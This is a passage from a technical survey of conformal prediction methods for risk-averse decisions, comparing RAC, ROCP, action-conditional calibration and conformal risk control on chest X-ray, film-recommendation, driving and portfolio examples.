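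These sets are therefore poor descriptions of what is plausible. At α = 0.05, the set for an uncertain case omits the most likely condition. At α = 0.07, the method sends home the patients for whom the model's predictions are least certain, which is the loophole in the average certificate from the previous section. The sets also cannot serve as the nested credal sets that Hill proposed for decisions with different stakes.

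#### Utility-directed sets

A less radical approach keeps the score but designs it around the decision. In *Utility-Directed Conformal Prediction*, Cortes-Gomez, Patiño and colleagues (2025) build sets that account for a user-supplied loss function and still have the standard coverage guarantee. The loss can apply to the set itself, so a hospital could penalise sets that mix conditions treated by different departments, without listing its actions or their utilities.

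According to Kiyani and colleagues, the algorithms in this work need a loss that is roughly a sum of separate penalties for each outcome, or one that grows by less with each outcome added to the set. The maximin guarantee need not have either property. Kiyani and colleagues' experiments include a greedy score from this work, tailored to maximin. Like any fixed score, it gives nested sets.

### What risk-optimal conformal prediction changes

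ROCP has the same structure as RAC but a different measure of how good an action is at a given coverage. For an action a, let Q be the smallest loss that a stays at or below with probability at least t, and let M be its largest loss over all outcomes. ROCP chooses the action with the lowest value of

t × Q + (1−t) × M.

The second term is the loss from outcomes that the set may miss. RAC in effect uses only Q. ROCP then includes every outcome for which the chosen action's loss is at most Q. Like RAC, it uses a single β to divide coverage among patients.

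For the patient with a 0.90 probability of a normal lung, the two loss tables from the previous section give these values at coverage 0.90.

| Action | Milder table | Harsher table |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 0.90 × 0 + 0.10 × 10 = 1 | 0.90 × 0 + 0.10 × 100 = 10 |
| Testing | 0.90 × 6 + 0.10 × 6 = 6 | 0.90 × 6 + 0.10 × 6 = 6 |

At full coverage, testing is best under both tables, with a value of 6. Under the milder table, ROCP expands the patient's set from {Normal} to all four conditions when β exceeds (6 − 1)/0.10 = 50, compared with 60 for RAC. Under the harsher table, testing is already the better action at coverage 0.90, so full coverage makes the value only slightly worse, and ROCP includes all four conditions whenever β exceeds 1/3. RAC still does so only when β exceeds 60, because making untreated pneumonia ten times worse does not change the utility that taking no action reaches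 with probability 0.90.

ROCP calibrates β by trying each candidate outcome, and its sets have marginal coverage for the same reason as RAC's. The agent then applies the expected-loss rule to the final set, using the overall level α for every patient, even if ROCP built that patient's set for a coverage of 0.90 or 0.99. Wang and Dobriban expect ROCP to come close to the lowest achievable risk when the model's probabilities are accurate, but they do not prove it.

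### Decisions that vary continuously

Both methods go through a finite list of actions, but an investor who divides money among 15 stocks has infinitely many possible portfolios. Finding the one with the best value at risk is generally intractable. Researchers have instead used robust optimisation, in which the agent chooses the decision with the lowest worst-case loss over a set of outcomes. If the set is a box or an ellipsoid and the loss has a suitable form, standard software can find this decision quickly.

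Hu, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Conformal Robustness Control* how conformal prediction entered this field. Chancellor Johnstone and Bruce Cox in 2021, and Yash Patel and colleagues in 2024, used it to make the sets large enough for the required coverage. Christopher Yeh and colleagues, also in 2024, trained the predictive model to lower the loss of the resulting decision as well, so the shape of the set reflects both the decision and the data.

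#### Coverage can be more than the agent needs

Hu and colleagues argue that these methods are too cautious because they require coverage. The agent only needs its certificate (for losses, an upper bound) to hold with probability at least 1−α, and that certificate can hold even when the set omits the true outcome.

A portfolio of two stocks with α = 0.1 illustrates the point. The prediction set is a circle in the plane of possible returns. For any fixed portfolio, the returns that give a particular loss lie on a straight line. The line for the worst loss in the circle touches the circle's edge, and every return on the better side of that line satisfies the certificate, even if it is outside the circle. A circle with 90% coverage gave a certificate of 1.93, which held 98% of the time. A circle with 56% coverage gave a certificate of 1.25, which held 90% of the time, and the average loss fell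 from 0.32 to 0.17.

The gain arises because the software requires circles, ellipsoids or boxes, which poorly fit the region on the better side of the line. This gain is consistent with the theorem that suitable prediction sets lose nothing, because the theorem allows sets of any shape.

The method of Hu and colleagues searches for the set parameters that give the lowest average certificate, subject to the certificate holding in at least 1−α of the labelled cases. The number of cases where it holds jumps as the parameters change, so they replace this count with a smooth approximation that gradient methods can handle. The guarantee is then approximate and improves with more data. To get an exact guarantee, they hold back some cases and calibrate the size of the set by trying candidate outcomes. The calibrated set has coverage of at least 1−α, but it may no longer be an ellipsoid or a box.

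#### Stocks and batteries

In their main test with real data, Hu and colleagues used daily returns of 64 US stocks from 2012 to 2020. They repeatedly drew 15 of the stocks at random and chose portfolios from those 15. The averages below are for ellipsoidal sets with α = 0.1, in per cent per day, and a negative loss is a gain.

| What the method requires | Certificate | Realised loss | How often the certificate held |
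|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 6.345 | −0.069 | 99.9% |
| Coverage, with the model trained on the decision | 4.995 | −0.071 | 98.6% |
| Only that the certificate holds | 1.028 | −0.077 | 90.8% |

The certificate improved greatly, but the average gain rose only from 0.069% to 0.077%, so the investor mainly gets a more accurate statement of the risk. This can still matter, since someone who reads that a portfolio could lose 6% in a day may decide not to invest. Hu and colleagues also report lower certificates and losses in a task where a controller charges and discharges a battery over 24 hours as electricity prices change.

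They compared their method with RAC on simulated returns for two assets, after dividing the portfolios and returns into a finite grid. Their method had an average certificate of 1.38. RAC's fell from 1.73 on the coarsest grids of returns to 1.58 on the finest, so some of the gap may come from the grid. The features also carried no information about returns, so RAC had nothing to gain from dividing coverage among cases. RAC is hard to extend to many dimensions, however. With 15 stocks and only eight intervals for each return, the grid would have about 35 trillion cells.

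### How RAC and ROCP performed

#### Chest X-rays

Kiyani and colleagues tested RAC on a public database of chest X-rays from patients with the four conditions. They trained an image classifier on 70% of the images, calibrated on 10% and tested on 20%. They compared RAC with maximin applied to sets from three conformal scores, including the greedy score. They also compared it with best response to the classifier's probabilities, after calibrating those probabilities for the decision.

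RAC had the highest average certificate at every α tested. It also had higher average utility than the other methods that use sets. Best response had the highest average utility of all, but it took no action for over 60% of the patients with COVID-19. At α = 0.02, RAC took no action for fewer than 10% of these patients, and its average utility was less than 5% below that of best response.

The utilities help to explain the 60%. If the only possibilities are COVID-19 and a normal lung, no action is the best response whenever the probability of COVID-19 is below 3/7 (about 43%). The classifier probably gave many COVID-19 patients a probability below that. Best response accepts these errors because sparing healthy patients a needless test makes up for them. RAC tests far more of the COVID-19 patients, and the small fall in average utility suggests that the extra tests did little harm under this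 table.

#### Film recommendations

The second experiment used MovieLens, a collection of film ratings from 1 to 5. A system decides whether to recommend a film to a user. The utility of recommending it is the user's rating minus 3, and the utility of not recommending it is 0. Under maximin, the system recommends a film only if the prediction set contains no rating below 3. With α = 0.05, RAC recommended 75% fewer films the user had rated 1 or 2 than best response did, but its average utility was 15% lower.

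This is less clearly a good trade than it was for the X-rays. The utilities already include a penalty for a bad recommendation, and best response takes it into account. Kiyani and colleagues point out that bad recommendations can undermine users' trust, but the company could account for that by setting the utility of a bad recommendation below −2. Best response would then make fewer of them too. RAC is easier to justify if the company wants a limit on how often users are disappointed, or if it doubts the model's probabilities.

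#### The tenfold penalty

Wang and Dobriban repeated the X-ray experiment with 20 random splits of the data. Under the milder loss table, ROCP and RAC had similar worst-case expected losses. ROCP had a slightly higher average loss but made fewer critical mistakes, in which a patient with a serious condition gets the worst available action. Best response again had the lowest average loss but made many more critical mistakes.

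They also applied both action rules to the same sets, built with conformal scores that ignore the decision. Under the milder table, the results were nearly identical. We should expect this, because the two rules choose differently only when α is at least 0.5. The difference between ROCP and RAC here must therefore come mostly from how they build their sets.

With the tenfold penalty for serious errors, RAC's average loss rose sharply as α grew, while ROCP's stayed stable and close to best response's. ROCP also made almost no critical mistakes. The action rule now mattered too, and from α = 0.05 upwards the expected-loss rule did better than maximin on the same sets. This fits the previous section's thresholds for the harsher table, which lie between about 0.03 and 0.06.

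#### A toy driving task

The last experiment uses photographs from a driving dataset. An object detector estimates whether there is something close ahead, a vehicle close on the left and a vehicle close on the right, which gives eight possible states. The agent can keep going, stop, or steer left or right. Wang and Dobriban chose these losses:

| Action | Nothing close ahead | Something close ahead |
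|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0 | 60 |
| Stop | 6 | 2 |
| Steer left or right, that side clear | 5 | 3 |
| Steer left or right, that side occupied | 65 | 63 |

ROCP matched or beat every other method on average loss and worst-case expected loss at all values of α. RAC's average loss began to rise at about α = 0.03. ROCP also made fewer critical mistakes (here, actions that cause a collision).

Maximin can go wrong in this task because it ignores losses in states outside the set. Suppose the set contains two states, one with something ahead and one without, and the sides are clear in both. The worst loss over the set is 5 for steering and 6 for stopping, so maximin selects steering. But in a state outside the set, a vehicle may be beside the car, and steering into it would bring a loss of up to 65. The expected-loss rule assigns 5 + 60α to steering and 6 to stopping, so it selects stopping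 once α is above about 0.017.

### How far these results generalise

The result in the driving example also depends heavily on the chosen losses, which nobody measured. If stopping on a clear road had a loss of 4 instead of 6, maximin would stop too. The experiment involved no actual driving. The agent labels single photographs, and its actions don't affect what happens next.

The X-ray utilities, which Kiyani and colleagues generated with ChatGPT, have a similar status. The table gives additional testing a fixed value as a final action, although in practice a doctor would then act on the test result. Small changes in the utilities can also matter. If testing a healthy patient were worth 7 instead of 4, the patient with a 0.90 probability of a normal lung would move to full coverage at β = 30 instead of 60. Neither group tested what happens when the utilities used to build the sets are wrong.

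Each group also reports the quantity its method is designed to optimise, which is the average certificate for Kiyani and colleagues and the worst-case expected loss for Wang and Dobriban. Success on these measures shows that the algorithms work as intended, but it is weak evidence that an agent should prefer one objective to the other. Average realised loss is a more neutral measure. On the X-rays, it was slightly lower for RAC under the milder table and clearly lower for ROCP under the harsher one at larger values of α. Best response did at least as well as either method under both tables.

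The case for using sets in these experiments therefore rests on avoiding critical mistakes, but a rule can do that by always choosing a cautious action. A doctor who tests everyone makes no critical mistakes on the X-rays, and a car that always stops never collides. Counting critical mistakes also ignores errors that are bad but not the worst available. For example, giving antibiotics to a patient with COVID-19 has a utility of 3 out of 10 but does not count as a critical mistake.

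Building a set around one table of utilities also limits who can use it. A second hospital with fewer quarantine beds can still rely on the coverage of the first hospital's sets, but the sets may omit or include the wrong conditions for its own decisions. It would need to rerun the method with its own utilities, which requires the model's probabilities and the calibration data. Kiyani and colleagues leave open whether a single prediction could serve many risk-averse agents with different utilities, as suitably calibrated probabilities can serve agents that maximise expected utility.

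## Does the guarantee hold for each action the agent takes?

Utility certificates that hold for 95% of patients overall can fail much more often among patients who receive a particular action. Suppose a system recommends actions for 1,000 patients at α = 0.05, with these results.

| Action | Patients | Certificate holds | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 300 | 279 | 93% |
| Antibiotics | 60 | 54 | 90% |
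| Quarantine | 40 | 26 | 65% |
| Testing | 600 | 591 | 98.5% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The system meets its overall target, but its certificates for quarantine fail 35% of the time. Rare actions can have the highest failure rates. If a share q of patients receives an action, its certificates can fail at a rate of up to α/q, where α is the overall failure rate allowed. With α = 5%, the certificates for an action that 5% of patients or fewer receive could all fail.

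RAC can produce such splits by design. In the previous section's example of a hospital with two kinds of patients, RAC sends home 40% of all patients, and one in ten of those sent home is ill.

### A constraint for every action

Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, replace the overall requirement with one for each action:

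Pr[u(a(X),Y) ≥ ν(X) | a(X) = a] ≥ 1−α for every action a.

The guarantee holds for each action if the prediction sets have action-conditional coverage, which means that among the patients for whom maximin selects a given action, the set contains the true condition with probability at least 1−α. This makes each action's certificates valid in the same way that marginal coverage makes certificates valid overall.

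With the X-ray utilities, maximin selects testing for every set with more than one member, so at α = 0.05 the requirement is that at least 95% of the patients sent home are healthy, at least 95% of those given antibiotics have pneumonia, and at least 95% of those quarantined have COVID-19.

A hospital could calibrate a threshold for each of these groups if it knew in advance which patients were in each, but membership depends on the sets. In the example above, all 40 patients in quarantine have the set {COVID-19}. If the hospital adds pneumonia to some of these sets to improve their coverage, maximin selects testing for those patients instead. This moves them from the quarantine group to the testing group and changes the coverage of both. The hospital therefore has to determine the sets and the groups together.

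### A separate threshold for each action

RAC maximises θ(x,t) + βt, with one β for everyone. The method of Zhu and colleagues, action-conditional risk-averse calibration (AC-RAC), has a separate number λ for each action. It maximises

θ(x,t) + λₐ × (t − (1−α)),

where θ(x,t) is still the best guarantee at coverage t and a is the action that provides it. Coverage above 1−α earns credit, and coverage below it incurs a penalty.

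Take two patients who will probably go home. The model gives one a 0.90 probability of a normal lung and the other 0.97, with the remainder spread over the three illnesses. At α = 0.05, and with λ for testing at 0, the method compares these values:

| Probability of a normal lung | No action | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 − 0.05λ | 4 |
| 0.97 | 10 + 0.02λ | 4 |

Here λ is the number for taking no action. Once λ passes 120, the doubtful patient gets a test, but the clearer patient goes home no matter how high λ gets. Raising β in RAC would eventually send both patients for testing, the clearer one at β = 200.

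#### Calibration by pinball loss

For a given action, each calibration case has a score s, which is the smallest λ at which the set contains the true condition. To choose λ, AC-RAC minimises the pinball loss, which is

- (1−α) × (s − λ) if the score is above λ, and
- α × (λ − s) if it is not.

At α = 0.05, a threshold that is too low adds 19 times as much loss as one that is too high by the same amount. Suppose 100 cases receive an action and ten of their scores are above λ. A small increase in λ reduces the loss on those ten at a total rate of 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 and increases the loss on the other 90 at a total rate of 90 × 0.05 = 4.5, so λ should rise. The two rates are equal when five scores are above λ, which is 95% coverage.

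Because the groups change with the thresholds, AC-RAC repeats three steps:

1. Assign each case the action that follows from the current thresholds.
2. Measure coverage among the cases with each action.
3. Raise an action's λ if its coverage is below 1−α, and lower it if coverage is above.

As in RAC, the hospital repeats the fit for each condition that the new patient might have.

Zhu and colleagues state that exchangeability then guarantees coverage of at least 1−α for each action. In their proof, however, they group patients by the action that follows from the thresholds fitted with the true condition, while the doctor acts on the final set, which combines a separate fit for each condition. With many calibration cases, one extra case barely moves the thresholds, so the two actions should nearly always agree, but the proof does not rule out a difference. The proof that the three steps converge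 also relies on an inequality for convex functions, and the loss may not be convex when cases switch groups.

### Why the link to the ideal policy runs one way

For the overall guarantee, Kiyani and colleagues could turn any valid policy into prediction sets that do at least as well. When the guarantee must hold for each action, sets with action-conditional coverage always give a valid policy with the same average certificate, but some valid policies have no equivalent sets.

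The conversion fails because it can change the action. In the earlier example, it replaced antibiotics with testing, which improved the decision while preserving the overall guarantee. But when the guarantee must hold for each action, moving the patient into the testing group matters because that group's coverage may then fall below the target.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the drawback with two actions. A safe default is moderately good for every outcome, while a specialised action is best for a few easy cases and poor for the rest. An unrestricted policy can reserve the specialised action for the easy cases, but an agent that acts on sets has to take it wherever maximin selects it. This can include borderline cases, which can lower coverage among the cases that receive the specialised action. To restore coverage, the agent needs larger sets, which may cause maximin to select the default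 for some cases instead.

Some of what the agent loses in this way is not worth having. In the hospital with two kinds of patients, only 90% of the first kind are healthy, so AC-RAC does not allow the hospital to send them home at α = 0.05. The hospital tests everyone, and the average certificate is 5.8. An unrestricted policy could send all patients of the first kind home, giving half of them a certificate of 10 and the other half a certificate of 0. A certificate of 0 never fails, so 95% of the group's certificates would hold, and the hospital's average would rise to 6.2. But the doctor would be sending people home with a worthless promise to lower the group's failure rate. Sets prevent this, because a certificate of 0 for sending a patient home corresponds to the set of all four conditions, and maximin then selects testing.

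### What happened in the experiments

#### Chest X-rays

Zhu and colleagues used the same X-ray database, utilities and data split as Kiyani and colleagues. They compared AC-RAC with RAC, with maximin over sets from two standard conformal scores, and with best response to calibrated probabilities. They report that, at α = 0.05, only AC-RAC kept miscoverage near the target for all four actions. The other set-based methods miscovered too often for some actions and too rarely for others.

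The methods also recommended very different actions.

| Method | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC-RAC | 4.9% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 91.3% |
| RAC | 30.9% | 0.7% | 0% | 68.4% |
| Score based on each condition's probability | 4.7% | 0.1% | 0% | 95.1% |
| Score based on cumulative probability | 12.5% | 0.5% | 0% | 87.0% |
| Best response | 44.5% | 1.8% | 0% | 53.7% |

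Only AC-RAC ever recommended quarantine, for 115 of the 4,234 test patients. The other methods have no miscoverage rate for that action.

Critical mistakes fell from 3.99% of patients under RAC to 0.35% under AC-RAC. RAC sent home 1,310 patients and made 169 critical mistakes, while AC-RAC sent home 206 and made 15. If every critical mistake was sending an ill patient home, the miss rates for that action were 12.9% and 7.3%, which match the coverage of 87.1% and 92.7% that Zhu and colleagues report for one unnamed action. AC-RAC thus came much closer to the 5% target but did not reach it. With only 206 patients sent home, chance could explain the remaining gap.

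Zhu and colleagues call the loss in the average certificate modest, but the loss in realised utility looks larger. On the same assumption about critical mistakes, AC-RAC sent home about 950 fewer healthy patients than RAC and about 154 fewer ill ones. Testing a healthy patient instead of sending them home lowers utility by 6 points, and testing an ill one raises it by 7 to 9. If AC-RAC tested all of these patients, average utility fell by about one point on the ten-point scale.

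They also argue that AC-RAC is not much more cautious than RAC, because its sets had 3.37 members on average and RAC's had 3.25. But RAC's average is hard to reconcile with its recommendations. If RAC tested 68.4% of patients, the rest had sets with one member, so the average could have been at most 0.316 × 1 + 0.684 × 4 = 3.05. The share of patients who get a test is a better measure of caution, and it rose from 68% with RAC to 91% with AC-RAC.

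#### Film recommendations

Zhu and colleagues report that, on the MovieLens ratings, AC-RAC was again the only method to keep miscoverage at or below the target both for the films it recommended and for the films it did not. It made far fewer critical mistakes than the other methods, and its average utility stayed within 5% of RAC's.

The guarantee matters only for the films the agent recommends, because the user sees only those. Not recommending a film is worth 0 whatever the user would have thought of it (apart from a small adjustment to break ties), so the certificate for that action cannot fail. Also requiring 95% coverage for films the agent doesn't recommend makes the sets more accurate but doesn't make the decision any safer.

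### Rare actions and long lists of actions

AC-RAC needs a finite list of actions. An investor could group the possible portfolios into a finite list, but a longer list leaves fewer calibration cases for each action. In a test with up to ten actions on the X-ray data, AC-RAC's rate of critical mistakes stayed below 0.4%, though overall coverage rose as high as 98%, above the required 95%.

Even a short list can contain rare actions. Zhu and colleagues show that if cases are independent and scores do not tie, an action's coverage exceeds 1−α by at most

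number of actions / ((n+1) × probability of the action).

With about 2,100 calibration X-rays, excess coverage is at most 0.2 percentage points for testing. For quarantine, the limit is 7 points, which would take coverage past 100%, so the bound does not restrict how cautious the method can be with that action.

Coverage with a single calibration set can also fall short of the target. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) bounds this shortfall for groups fixed in advance, and the bound is inversely proportional to the group's share of cases. Quarantine would have about 58 calibration cases. By the first section's formula, coverage in a group of that size varies by about 3 percentage points from one calibration set to another.

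Zhu and colleagues tested this limit by reducing one action's share of the calibration cases from 5.3% to 0.1%. AC-RAC's coverage for that action stayed at about 93%. But 0.1% of the calibration set is about two X-rays, too few to estimate a 95% threshold, so coverage may not be as stable at another hospital.

#### When the action changes the outcome

AC-RAC assumes that the action does not affect the outcome. When it does, and each treatment has its own prediction set, coverage for each treatment separately does not guarantee the same coverage for the chosen treatment. Suppose the sets for two treatments each omit the true outcome for 5% of patients, and these are different patients. Omitting a bad outcome makes a treatment look better, so maximin may select the treatment with the wrong set for each of these patients. The chosen treatment's set would then omit the true outcome for 10% of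 patients.

*Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* therefore requires the sets to cover the outcome of the action the agent chooses when using them, a requirement it calls policy-coupled coverage. The paper shows that maximin is then optimal for an agent that wants high certificates. The guarantee averages over all chosen actions, so coverage could still fail often for a rarely chosen action.

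### Guarantees by group, condition and action

A hospital can also ask for coverage within a group of patients or among patients with a particular condition. Kiyani and colleagues list these two kinds of coverage and action-conditional safety as separate aims, and the three serve different decisions.

| Coverage among patients who share | Decision it serves |
|---|---|
| Features known in advance | Whether to use the system for patients at the bedside machine |
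| A true condition | Whether a screening programme will miss too many COVID-19 cases |
| A recommended action | Whether to follow a recommendation to quarantine |

A doctor who has to act does not know the patient's true condition, and so cannot use a guarantee for everyone with COVID-19 to judge how far to trust a recommendation. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have COVID-19. The prediction sets contain the true condition for 48 of these 50 patients and for 904 of the other 950, so coverage is at least 95% in both groups. But if 30 patients with COVID-19 and 30 without it have the set {COVID-19}, half of the 60 patients quarantined on that basis do not have the disease. Because the group without COVID-19 is much larger, even a small error rate in it can produce as many wrong recommendations as right ones.

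A guarantee for each action can likewise fail to protect patients with a rare condition. If the hospital sends home 900 people and 95% of them are healthy, the other 45 could include nearly everyone with COVID-19. Screening programmes should therefore require coverage for each condition, while doctors deciding on treatment should require coverage for each action.

Groups fixed in advance matter when errors could mainly affect certain people, which is the concern that motivates *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups* (2026). They are also easier to calibrate, because changing the sets does not change who is in each group. Using a separate threshold for each group does not work when groups overlap, as frail patients and patients over 80 do, but *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) gives a randomised method with exact coverage in each group.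 AC-RAC extends that method to groups that depend on the sets.

When some conditions have few calibration cases, *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) pools conditions with similar score distributions and gives each pool a single threshold. The guarantee then holds for the pool as a whole, and for each condition in it only if their scores have the same distribution. Pooling actions would be less useful to the doctor, because with a single threshold for antibiotics and quarantine, a low failure rate for one could again offset a high failure rate for the other.

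## Can the loss of decisions be controlled directly?

Coverage counts every set that omits the truth as one error, whether the resulting action is harmless or disastrous. An agent that cares about harm could calibrate harm directly. Conformal risk control does this with labelled cases collected in advance. Conformal decision theory adjusts the agent's caution after each loss, so it needs neither labelled cases nor prediction sets.

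### Conformal risk control

In *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) consider a family of rules that differ only in a number λ, where a higher λ means more caution. Each rule in their examples produces a set, but their theorem is only about losses, so it also applies to rules that produce actions.

Suppose a hospital sends home every patient whose predicted probability of illness is below 1 − λ, and tests everyone else. At λ = 1, it tests everyone. In line with the first section's utilities, the loss is 1 for sending home a patient with pneumonia or COVID-19 and 0.9 for sending home one with lung opacity. Every other case has a loss of 0.

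The method requires that a higher λ never increases the loss for any patient. It also requires a known maximum loss B, which is 1 here, and a setting so cautious that no patient's loss exceeds the target α. (In this section α is the permitted average loss, which need not be a rate of miscoverage.) The hospital then picks the smallest λ for which

(total loss on the n calibration cases + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

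With 999 calibration patients and a target of 0.05, the total loss plus 1 must be at most 50. The total loss can therefore be at most 49, an average of about 0.049 per patient. Suppose the hospital considers four settings.

| λ | Patients sent home | Total loss | Total at most 49? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 420 | 71.3 | No |
| 0.85 | 350 | 52.6 | No |
| 0.90 | 300 | 49.0 | Yes |
| 0.95 | 190 | 20.8 | Yes |

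It chooses λ = 0.90. At that setting it would have sent home 40 calibration patients with pneumonia or COVID-19 and ten with lung opacity, for a total loss of 40 + 9 = 49.

#### Why the expected loss stays below the target

The proof resembles the one for coverage.

1. Imagine that the hospital already knew the new patient's condition. It could then find the smallest λ at which all 1,000 patients have an average loss of at most 0.05. Call this value λ*.
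2. The order of the patients does not affect λ*, and under exchangeability the new patient is equally likely to be any of the 1,000. The new patient's expected loss at λ* is therefore at most 0.05.
3. The hospital does not know the condition, so it assumes the largest possible loss, which is 1. This assumption can only lead it to choose a λ at least as high as λ*. Since the loss never increases with λ, the expected loss at the chosen λ is also at most 0.05.

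The method is only slightly more cautious than necessary. If cases are independent and the loss is unlikely to jump at any particular λ, the expected loss is at least α − 2B/(n+1), which is 0.048 in the hospital's case.

Split conformal prediction is the special case in which the loss is 1 when the set omits the truth and 0 otherwise. At most 49 of the 999 calibration sets may then omit the truth, so the threshold is the 950th smallest score, as in the first section.

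Angelopoulos and colleagues also show how to limit how often large losses occur. The agent defines a new loss that is 1 when the original loss exceeds some level and 0 otherwise, and controls the average of this new loss. This gives a guarantee like a utility certificate, but with the same level for every patient.

#### How close the loss came to the target

They tested the method on four tasks, with 1,000 random splits of the data for each.

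| Task | Loss | Calibration cases | Target | Mean loss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining gut polyps | Share of polyp pixels missed | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.0987 | 0.0114 |
| Listing objects in a photograph | Share of objects missed | 4,000 | 0.10 | 0.0996 | 0.0052 |
| Classifying an image within a hierarchy | Distance from the true class | 30,000 | 0.05 | 0.0499 | 0.0011 |
| Answering questions | Mismatch with the best reference answer | 2,500 | 0.30 | 0.2996 | 0.0150 |

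The mean loss was just below the target every time, but the loss in a single split could easily be above it. If the results for polyps are roughly normally distributed, about 45% of the splits exceeded the target.

The average can also hide frequent failures for one action, as it did for utility certificates in the previous section. At λ = 0.90, one in six of the 300 patients sent home was ill.

When calibration data are scarce, the allowance for the new case's loss leaves part of the permitted risk unused. In *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, Bai and Ramdas (2026) calculate the unused part for each possible complete sample and use it to permit less cautious settings. In an image classification test with 50 calibration cases and a target of 15%, conformal risk control had an average loss of 14.21% and an average set size of 10.77 labels.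 Their method raised the average loss to 14.95% and reduced the average set size to 8.92 labels. The hospital would gain less, because its allowance is only 1/1,000.

### A guarantee for the calibration set the hospital has

Like marginal coverage, the 5% limit is an average over possible calibration sets, but a hospital that keeps the same λ for years may want to know whether its own λ is safe. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of λ as hypothesis testing. It guarantees that, with probability at least 1−δ over calibration draws, the long-run average loss at the chosen λ is at most α. If δ = 0.1 and many hospitals each draw their own calibration data, we should expect at least 90% of them to choose a λ that meets the target.

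*Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) sets out the procedure step by step.

1. For each candidate setting, take as the null hypothesis that its long-run loss is at least α.
2. Calculate the average loss R on m independent calibration cases. If R is below α, Hoeffding's inequality gives a p-value of exp(−2m(α − R)²).
3. Keep the settings whose p-values are low enough, after correcting for the number of settings tested.

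With 999 cases, a target of 0.05 and a single candidate, the p-value is below 0.1 only if the total loss is at most 16, whereas conformal risk control allows up to 49. With 100 candidates, the simplest correction lowers the p-value threshold to 0.1/100 = 0.001. Even a candidate with no losses has a p-value of about 0.007, so no candidate would pass.

Much of this strictness comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which is loose when losses are rare. If every loss were 0 or 1, an exact binomial test of a single candidate would allow about 40 losses. The hospital could also test the settings in a fixed order, starting with the most cautious and stopping at the first failure, and would then not need to divide δ. The high-probability guarantee would still require more caution, but it protects against an unlucky calibration set. This matters most when the calibration set is small and the hospital will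 not recalibrate soon.

### When more caution can increase the loss

The hospital's loss so far leaves out any loss from testing healthy patients. In the milder loss table from an earlier section, with its entries divided by 10, testing a healthy patient has a loss of 0.6. Raising λ then reduces the loss for some ill patients but increases it for some healthy ones. Other losses can also rise or fall as λ increases, such as the error rate among the cases where a system does not abstain.

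Without monotonicity, a setting more cautious than λ* may have a higher loss, so step 3 of the proof fails. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss can then come arbitrarily close to the maximum B. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) explains how this happens with an artificial example in which every setting except the most cautious has a long-run loss above the target.

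Suppose there are 99 calibration cases, the target is 5%, and each bad setting causes a loss of 1 in 10% of cases, independently of the other settings. A bad setting passes if it causes at most four losses, which happens about 2.5% of the time. With 20 bad settings, the expected loss is 4.0%. With 100, at least one will probably pass, and the expected loss is 9.2%. More data solves the problem. With 999 cases, a bad setting has less than a one in a million chance of passing. In practice, neighbouring settings also have similar losses, so there are fewer independent chances for a bad one to pass.

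#### Ways to restore the guarantee

An agent can make any loss monotone by replacing its value at each λ with the largest value at that λ or any higher one. This keeps the guarantee, but it can make the method far too cautious. In the hospital's case, the largest loss for a healthy patient is 0.6, at λ = 1. The modified loss for a healthy patient is therefore 0.6 at every λ, so no λ can meet a 5% target unless hardly any patients are healthy.

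Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, instead measures how stable the choice of λ is. Suppose that leaving a case out of the data used to choose λ raises the average loss on the left-out cases by at most β. Then a procedure that would meet a target of α − β with data that included the new case meets the target α without it. For monotone losses, β is 0 and this gives the original guarantee. In a polyp task with 500 calibration images, where the loss was the share of marked pixels that contained no polyp, he estimated β at about 0.00007. Correcting for β made almost no difference, and Learn then Test was more cautious. But he estimates β by resampling the calibration data, and leaves a guarantee for that estimate to future work.

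Aldirawi and colleagues derive a correction that requires no estimate of stability. It scales roughly as the square root of log(m)/n, where m is the number of settings and n is the number of calibration cases. For 100 settings and losses between 0 and 1, the correction is 0.056 with 1,000 calibration cases, 0.018 with 10,000 and 0.008 with 50,000. A hospital with a target of 0.05 could not use it with 1,000 cases, because the correction is larger than the target. With 10,000, the hospital would lower its target to about 0.032. They also prove that, in the worst case, the excess loss of uncorrected conformal risk control is of this order.

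The correction was tested on object detection in photographs, with a loss that penalises both overlooking objects and reporting too many. The target loss was 0.33, and calibration used 2,500 images.

| Method | Splits with test loss above target | Average detections per image |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | About 48% | 5.1 |
| The same, with a monotone version of the loss | About 2% | 12.6 |
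| The same, with the correction | About 1% | 8.7 |

A method that controls the average loss can exceed the target in about half of the splits, so the 48% does not mean that conformal risk control failed. Its average loss was close to the target. The 1% does not confirm the corrected method's formal guarantee, because that guarantee requires the last setting in the list to have a long-run loss below the corrected target. That target is about 0.29 by the formula, and the measured loss at that setting was about 0.32.

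### Adjusting caution after each loss

All these methods need a batch of labelled cases that resemble the future ones. A robot moving through a crowd rarely has one, because its own movements affect what it meets next. In *Conformal Decision Theory*, Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) therefore use the losses from the agent's own past decisions. Their guarantee requires no assumptions about how the data arise, so it holds even if an adversary chooses every outcome.

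The agent again has a number λ, but here a higher λ means bolder decisions. After each decision it observes a loss between 0 and 1 and updates λ:

new λ = old λ + η × (ε − loss).

Here ε is the target for the average loss and η is a step size. If ε = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a loss of 1 lowers λ by 0.095 and a loss of 0 raises it by 0.005. After a single loss of 1, λ therefore takes 19 decisions with no loss to return to its previous value.

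Becoming more cautious controls the loss only if enough caution eventually keeps it low. The agent's rules are eventually safe if there is a level λ_safe and a number of steps K such that, whatever happens in the world, the average loss is at most ε over any K consecutive steps in which λ stays at or below λ_safe. K can exceed 1 because a moving robot may need several steps to get out of someone's way.

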